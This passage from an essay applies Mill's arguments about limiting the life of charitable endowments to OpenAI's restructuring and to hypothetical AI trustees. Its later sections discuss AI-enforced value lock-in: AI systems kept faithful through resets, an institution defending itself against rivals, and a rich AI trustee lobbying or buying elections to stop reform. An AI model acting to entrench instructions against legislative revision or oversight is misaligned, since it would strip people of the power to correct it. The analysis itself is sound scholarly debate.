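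But the same freedom removes any pressure to stop when an experiment fails. An endowed school can teach badly for a century without having to close, as an unpopular shop would. Mill's answer was to protect new endowments only for a limited term. Reich's argument supports waiting for results, perhaps for fifty years, but it gives much less support to a foundation meant to last for ever.

If a founder names only a broad aim, such as curing disease, his trustees can try one method after another for as long as the money lasts. If he also fixes the method, he has paid for one experiment, and there is no scientific reason to keep repeating it after it has given its result. Lechterman's objection to control based on false beliefs about the distant future applies mainly to this second kind of founder. It would be reasonable to give the first kind a longer protected term, and Mill's remark that the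 term might vary allows this.

### Schools and the market

Mill admitted that education was a special case, because schools would exist without endowments and even a very small minority can usually support a school of its own. His main defense of endowed schools was therefore that they could improve education.

Mill now sharpened his 1833 argument about parents and the market. A market supplies decent goods only if buyers can afford them, care enough about them and can judge them, and he thought education met none of these conditions. The country had already accepted that somebody must pay for the schooling of children whose parents were too poor, and Mill asked why it should not also help children whose parents were ignorant or selfish. He thought most parents considered only what would bring in money and what was customary in their class. He concluded that the way to improve schooling was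 to change the custom, which required some excellent schools that parents could compare with others, run by people who could wait years for their pupils to prove the value of the teaching.

Taxes could pay for such schools too, but Mill feared that schools governed by the state would all become alike and produce the same kind of character. He wanted the state to watch endowed schools and correct them when necessary. He also proposed to discourage idleness among teachers by making a large part of their pay depend on how many pupils they taught and how well those pupils did in examinations.

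Robert Lowe, the chancellor of the exchequer, wanted to leave education to free trade. His strongest objection to endowments was that they subsidise some schools, which can then undersell the rest. Mill replied that the price of wheat depends on what it costs to grow on the worst land the country still needs to farm, so the owners of good land charge the same price as the others and keep the difference rather than undersell them. He thought the costs of private schools would likewise set the price of schooling as long as the country needed those schools as well as the endowed ones.

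The Spectator agreed with Mill about endowments but rightly thought this a bad answer. A farmer on good land charges the full market price because nobody stops him. The governors of an endowed school, under public scrutiny, would keep fees down to what the school needed, and it would need less than its rivals because the endowment had paid for the building and part of the headmaster's salary. The reviewer also reminded Mill of a passage in his own *Political Economy* about women who knit stockings in their spare hours and can undersell people who knit for a living. The reviewer thought Mill should have admitted the injury and said that every new business suffers something similar when it competes with an old one. Mill could also have said that he intended the injury to bad private schools, since he wanted good endowed schools to make parents dissatisfied with them.

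Mill had sent written evidence on educational endowments to the Schools Inquiry Commission in 1866, and he was delighted with its report. The commissioners proposed to pool each district's endowments to support larger schools, and to spend the money chiefly on higher schooling for poor children who had done well in elementary school. Mill wrote that the poor had reason to complain "not that men are unequal, but that they are born so", and he believed nothing else would do as much as this plan to heal class differences.

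Governors of Christ's Hospital, a charity boarding school more than 300 years old, saw the plan differently. According to Hansard, the Duke of Richmond told the Lords that choosing pupils by examination would fill the school with "sharp boys" and shut out the destitute children it existed to help. Both uses of the money were good but they conflicted, and on Mill's principles Parliament was free to choose between them because the foundation was so old. The duke also argued that the school's founder might be said never to die, because new subscribers kept joining to support the existing system. A protected term can meet this objection only if it runs separately for each gift, rather than for the whole institution.

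### What Parliament did

The UK Parliament's *Endowed Schools Act 1869*, which became law on 2 August, set up commissioners who could rewrite the trusts of old school endowments, merge or divide them, and replace their governors. But the commissioners needed the governing body's consent to change an endowment, or any part of one, given less than fifty years before the Act.

The Spectator reported that the original bill had proposed a term of thirty years, and itself favoured thirty to forty. It argued that one generation is enough to find out whether an original plan suits its time and place, and that a longer term mostly keeps silly schemes alive. The history of Brown's hospital is a reason for some caution about this argument. A thirty-year term would have ended in 1882 if counted from the bequest, two years before Horsley arrived, but in 1901 if counted from the hospital's opening. Because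 a founder's plan can take decades to start, the date from which the term runs may matter as much as its length.

Some peers thought even fifty years too short. Salisbury moved to protect every endowment made since 1800 and lost by 42 votes to 29. Earl de Grey, for the government, reversed the usual argument about incentives. He said that people who had seen the results of obeying founders too strictly might not give at all if nobody could alter their arrangements for a century. Lord Cairns answered that such a person need only say in the will that Parliament may intervene. This seems right, so a long term need not deter a cautious founder. Cairns also liked the idea of a fixed rule from which founders would know how long the state would respect their wishes, but he pointed out that the bill was changing the rules for gifts already made.

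The fifty years in the Act matched the lower end of Mill's range but worked differently from his protected term, because Parliament counted them back from August 1869, which fixed the cutoff at August 1819. A school fund given in 1818 came under the commissioners at once, while the governors of one given in 1820 could still refuse them in 1900. Parliament removed the restriction only in 1948, when the younger fund was 128 years old, well past the age at which Mill would have let the state change its purpose. The Act also kept some very old instructions in force. If a founder had expressly required pupils to learn the doctrines of a particular church, and the school had always obeyed, the commissioners could not change the religious teaching without the governors' consent, though day pupils could opt out.

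Mill's last demand was that girls share equally in the endowments. Founders had often provided for both sexes, but boys had since taken nearly everything. At Christ's Hospital, founded for both, he counted 18 girls and 1,192 boys. According to Hansard, Henry Winterbotham, a Liberal MP, gave the Commons slightly different figures in June: 16 girls and 1,400 boys. He added that only £3,000 of the £300,000 to £400,000 a year covered by the bill went to girls, and proposed that the commissioners extend the benefits to girls "equally with boys". W. E. Forster, the minister in charge, sympathised but refused, because boys already had the money and equality would mean taking it from them. An attempt in the Lords to put girls on equal terms also failed. The Act required the commissioners to provide for girls "so far as conveniently may be".

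Although this was weak, it redirected large sums. A railway company had paid £91,000 for London land that a brewer, Richard Platt, had left to support Aldenham School, a boys' school in Hertfordshire. In 1875 the commissioners' scheme for the fund gave more than half of it to other schools, including £20,000 to the North London Collegiate School and the Camden School for Girls. Aldenham's headmaster called it "a violent act of confiscation". By Mill's rules it was not confiscation, because the protected term had expired long before, the money stayed in education and its new use was permanent.

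## AI systems and commitments meant to last: where Mill's reasoning applies

### OpenAI's charitable purpose

The Endowed Schools commissioners could rewrite old trusts even if the people who ran the schools objected. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the people in charge wanted the change, and public officials restrained them.

OpenAI began as a Delaware charity. Under its December 2015 certificate of incorporation, attached to its California *Initial Registration Form* (2017), its purpose was to fund research on artificial intelligence and the development and distribution of the technology. The technology was to benefit the public, OpenAI would seek to make it open source "when applicable", and the charity was not to exist for anyone's private gain. Its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to these purposes.

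By 2024 the charity controlled a large business, and its managers proposed to end that control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that this would violate the certificate and leave the attorneys general of California and Delaware unable to protect the public's interest. Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, in charge. The business became a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for shareholders but also has a declared public purpose.

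The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the attorney general's conditions. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, who may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A Foundation committee can stop a model's release. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or to give up its sole right to appoint the directors.

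The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with a stake in the company worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In May 2026 a jury rejected a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of the charity's first directors, had brought over the change, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The following month OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock-market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

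The charity was almost ten years old when the attorneys general accepted the new structure, so it was well within Mill's protected term of fifty to a hundred years. But the state was defending the original purpose against the trustees, so the case is more like Thomas Brown's animal hospital, where the staff moved towards human medicine, than like the Irish Church.

It is also hard to say whose intention Mill would have protected. Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, are both listed as directors on the 2017 form, and they ended up on opposite sides of the lawsuit. The founders dedicated the charity's property irrevocably in its certificate, but the bylaws made the directors the charity's only members and gave them a vote on any amendment to that certificate.

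Whether the new use is close to the old one depends on which description of the old one is right. Delaware's attorney general described the 2015 mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The 2015 certificate does not mention artificial general intelligence, and her version leaves out the certificate's reference to open source. The new structure looks faithful to her later wording, since the company must adopt the charity's mission as its own, but it is further from the certificate because investors now expect a private gain from the company. The Foundation's priorities include disease research as well as reducing the harms of AI. The Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months.

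Mill also required a new use to be permanent, and this one may not be. The Foundation's power to choose the company's directors comes from a special class of share. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole stake of about 26 per cent and still control the board. But the California agreement lets the Foundation's own directors decide whether to give up the special shares, and it promises the attorney general notice of such a change but no express veto. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. Mill would probably have approved of the resistance to the first plan, but he would have had less reason to trust the second, because it relies on those nine people to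 supervise themselves.

### How AI could keep an instruction in force

OpenAI's founders used the word "irrevocably", but it bound their successors for less than a decade. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that future founders could bind their successors for much longer. The paper assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

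A founder would first have to preserve his instructions. Writing records only a little of what its author thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. An AI system could discuss a founder's wishes with him at length, including the difficult cases, and then answer questions about them for as long as a computer stored it. It might even be possible to store an emulation of the founder's brain. Keeping several copies of the data would protect it against decay. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of damage, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong answer about three times in 10,000, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so they have to be in different places.

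Somebody also has to carry out the founder's instructions. Human employees want safety and status for themselves as well. AI systems could do all the work without such wishes if their designers knew how to give them only the founder's goal, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of the problem would be enough, because the systems would not need to be smarter than people and could be slow and expensive. But they can accept slow, expensive systems only because they assume an institution powerful enough to keep rival AI out of use. The trustee of an ordinary endowment would have to compete with other investors.

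Even a faithful system has to learn about the world, and learning might change its values. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system whenever a hard question came up, give it only the information needed to answer and ask for a ruling. It could give several copies the same information in different orders and check whether they agreed. Systems that had learned little could supervise those that had learned more. If an argument kept changing the systems' views, the institution could withhold it from them or, in the extreme case, stop philosophical or technical research altogether.

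The remaining threat is outside enemies. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution together and let it defend itself. It could then keep copies of everything all over the Earth and watch anyone who might build a rival. They conclude that it could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that AI systems can acquire the right goals and keep them. They argue that such an institution is feasible, but leave open whether anyone will build it.

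The result would be value lock-in, in which one set of values governs what happens for a very long time and nobody can revise it. An endowment with an AI trustee, meaning an AI system charged with carrying out a founder's instructions, does not have to defeat armies to last, because the state already protects a charity's property. So an AI trustee could outlast any human one without anybody taking over the world, but the state could still change the endowment's purpose, as Mill wanted.

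### Mill's premises and an AI trustee

Mill's argument for revision started from the founder's limited foresight, and a capable AI trustee does not remove this limit. Suppose the man who prescribed a schoolbook in 1400 had left such a trustee with a full record of his opinions. The trustee could work out whether he would have dropped the book after seeing it fail, which would settle one of Mill's doubts. But to find out what he would want after six centuries of new knowledge, it would have to let a simulation of him learn that knowledge too. If the simulation then rejected his original instructions, a cautious institution using the safeguards that *AGI and Lock-in* describes might treat the change as drift, discard that copy and start another. The methods that keep the trustee faithful can therefore stop it from finding out what the founder would want if he knew more. Someone has to decide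 in advance which changes of mind count as learning, and that takes more foresight than choosing a schoolbook.

Mill's time limit is also hard to apply to a founder who has been emulated. The protected term covers the founder's life and a moderate period afterwards. If the emulation is still giving instructions after three hundred years, it is unclear whether the founder has died, and if he has not, the term never runs out.

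AI might weaken Mill's argument about abuse by trustees more than any other part of his case. An AI trustee would have no relatives to appoint and no salary to draw for doing nothing. It could also resist the slow change of interest that drew Brown's hospital away from treating sick animals, though that change produced the hospital's best work. Mill's remedy for idleness was inspection, and inspectors could read an AI trustee's records more easily than they could follow the affairs of a City company.

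All this depends on the trustee staying faithful in situations nobody foresaw. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people knew less about how to predict and control advanced AI systems than about how to predict and control humans. They expected this to improve, because designers can test a system in many simulated situations, including ones meant to provoke bad conduct, and may one day be able to read its reasoning directly.

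But a test covers only the situations its designers think of, and a trustee meant to last for centuries will meet others. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, as one option, building systems that try to do what a central interpreter of the founder's goals would want, because such a system would ask the interpreter about unclear cases. An endowment could use a court as the interpreter, as human trustees already do when they cannot carry out a founder's instructions. This would make the trustee's mistakes easier to catch, and living judges would decide what the instructions meant.

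A perfectly faithful AI trustee could make a useless endowment harder to reform. Reformers in Mill's time attacked old endowments largely because trustees wasted or pocketed the money, and the scandals led Parliament to examine the endowments' purposes as well. If an AI trustee spent every pound exactly as a foolish founder had asked, the money would do no good, but there would be no scandal and nobody to blame, so a busy legislature might never review the endowment's purpose.

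Mill assumed there would be a legislature able to act. In the scenario in *AGI and Lock-in* there may be none, because the institution that upholds the founder's instructions is also the most powerful. In a less extreme case, the legislature exists but cannot enforce its decisions against the trustee, whose copies and investments may be in several countries, some with laws as favorable to perpetual trusts as Delaware's. Jefferson's warning that repeal is harder than it looks would also apply more strongly, since a rich trustee could pay for lawyers and political campaigns for centuries without ever losing interest.

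In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a short hold on power can become a long one. He imagines rulers who use ten secure years to gain another twenty, then use those to gain forty, and calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A protected term has the same weakness if the trustee can influence its length, because a trustee protected for fifty years would have enough time to lobby for a hundred.

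A term measured in calendar years may also be too long. Mill based its length partly on how far ahead a prudent man could see, given the pace of change he knew. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up technical and social change, since it could think much faster than people do. If a decade then brought as much change as a century did before, a prudent founder would see only five or ten years ahead. Mill's other reason for the term was to allow time to judge a new project, and that time would not shrink in proportion. A new kind of school, for example, still couldn't be judged until its pupils had grown up. The two reasons supported roughly the same term in 1869, but they might support very different terms for an endowment founded today.

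### Three per cent a year

A fund also grows if nobody spends any of it. At 3 per cent a year after inflation, it would be 1.03 to the power *t* times its original size after *t* years. The last column of the table compares this growth with that of an economy growing at 2 per cent a year.

| Years | Size of the fund | Size relative to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 19 times | 2.7 times |
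| 500 | 2.6 million times | about 130 times |

A gift of £1 million would be worth about £2.6 trillion in today's money after five hundred years, though this figure exaggerates its power because everyone else would be richer too. Even so, a fund that began at a thousandth of the country's yearly income would end at about 13 per cent of it, and one trustee would spend or withhold that money on the instructions of someone who had been dead for centuries. Most of the increase comes after Mill's term would have ended. The public could tolerate a silly purpose for the sake of experiment at fifty years, but by five hundred that purpose would be a large part of national policy.

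The result depends on the fund growing faster than the economy. Otherwise its share would never rise, and an endowment that spends its income each year doesn't compound like this. Human impatience has made it hard for trustees to let money accumulate for centuries, and Parliament restricted private accumulation after Thellusson's will. An AI trustee would remove the impatience, but a law limiting accumulation would still be needed.

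### Is lock-in likely?

MacAskill thinks events in the lifetimes of people now living could quite probably shape the very long-term future, but he finds "lock-in" an awkward name for this because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. He is more worried about rulers who could change course but never do. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which means that events could easily have gone differently but their effects last for a very long time. The history of endowments supports him. Parliament could have lifted the protection for school endowments given after 1819 at any time, but did not do so until 1948.

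The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such permanence is likely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias post responding to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he objects that MacAskill conflates two processes. In the first, an immortal power takes over the world and imposes its values, while in the second, competition among many parties gradually favours whichever values survive best. Hanson thinks the takeover would require a single AI to outgrow everyone else very quickly, which he considers improbable. He also denies that immortality makes values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last more or less indefinitely, yet their values change, and software decays in use even though people can copy it perfectly.

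Resetting and retesting AI systems is meant to prevent this kind of change, so his comparison with firms does not refute Finnveden and colleagues. The comparison does show, as they accept, that copying a trustee accurately is not enough.

Hanson's other warning matters more for Mill. In his book, MacAskill favours a long period of reflection and limits on competition between values. Hanson replies that any central body strong enough to enforce these could itself freeze values in place. A legislature with power over every endowment could do the same, and Mill saw a similar danger in Fitch's proposal. Mill's protected term limits the risk by preventing the legislature from intervening for a while, but it does not protect against a legislature that has itself become permanent.

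In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib would rather adapt markets and democratic government to the new conditions than design new institutions for the far future. They point out that no institution has ever had the uncontested dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. Groups that disagree might bargain for a permanent settlement and have AI enforce it, but Goldstein and Salib see no clear reason why those groups would want one when contracts and laws can already be made to last for different periods. They also value democracy for correcting mistakes. Voters need not know the best policy in advance, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the people responsible. This ability to correct mistakes becomes more useful as the future becomes harder to predict, an argument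 very close to Mill's case for perpetual revision.

They also argue that large early fortunes need not last, because owners who hoard a resource encourage others to invent substitutes, and neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. That is a good reason to doubt that the growing fund would earn steady returns for five centuries. It offers less assurance that the fortune would fade if the trustee held a little of everything and could move its money whenever an industry declined.

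Goldstein and Salib also suspect that locked-in values would do less harm than people fear, since markets serve even selfish buyers well. They admit that this assumes welfare means people getting what they prefer. Mill's argument about parents and the market is a reason to reject that assumption for education. A fund locked into teaching error would still do harm, even if markets supplied plenty of other goods.

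Goldstein and Salib's preference for existing institutions is easier to defend for an endowment than for the whole future of civilisation. Courts and legislatures already supervise trustees, and the attorneys general overseeing OpenAI obtained changes to a plan its managers wanted. But Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could damage the legislature itself. If AI systems had votes, and their makers could produce them cheaply and choose their opinions, whoever bought the most computing power could win elections. An AI trustee with enough money could then elect the Parliament responsible for revising its purpose.
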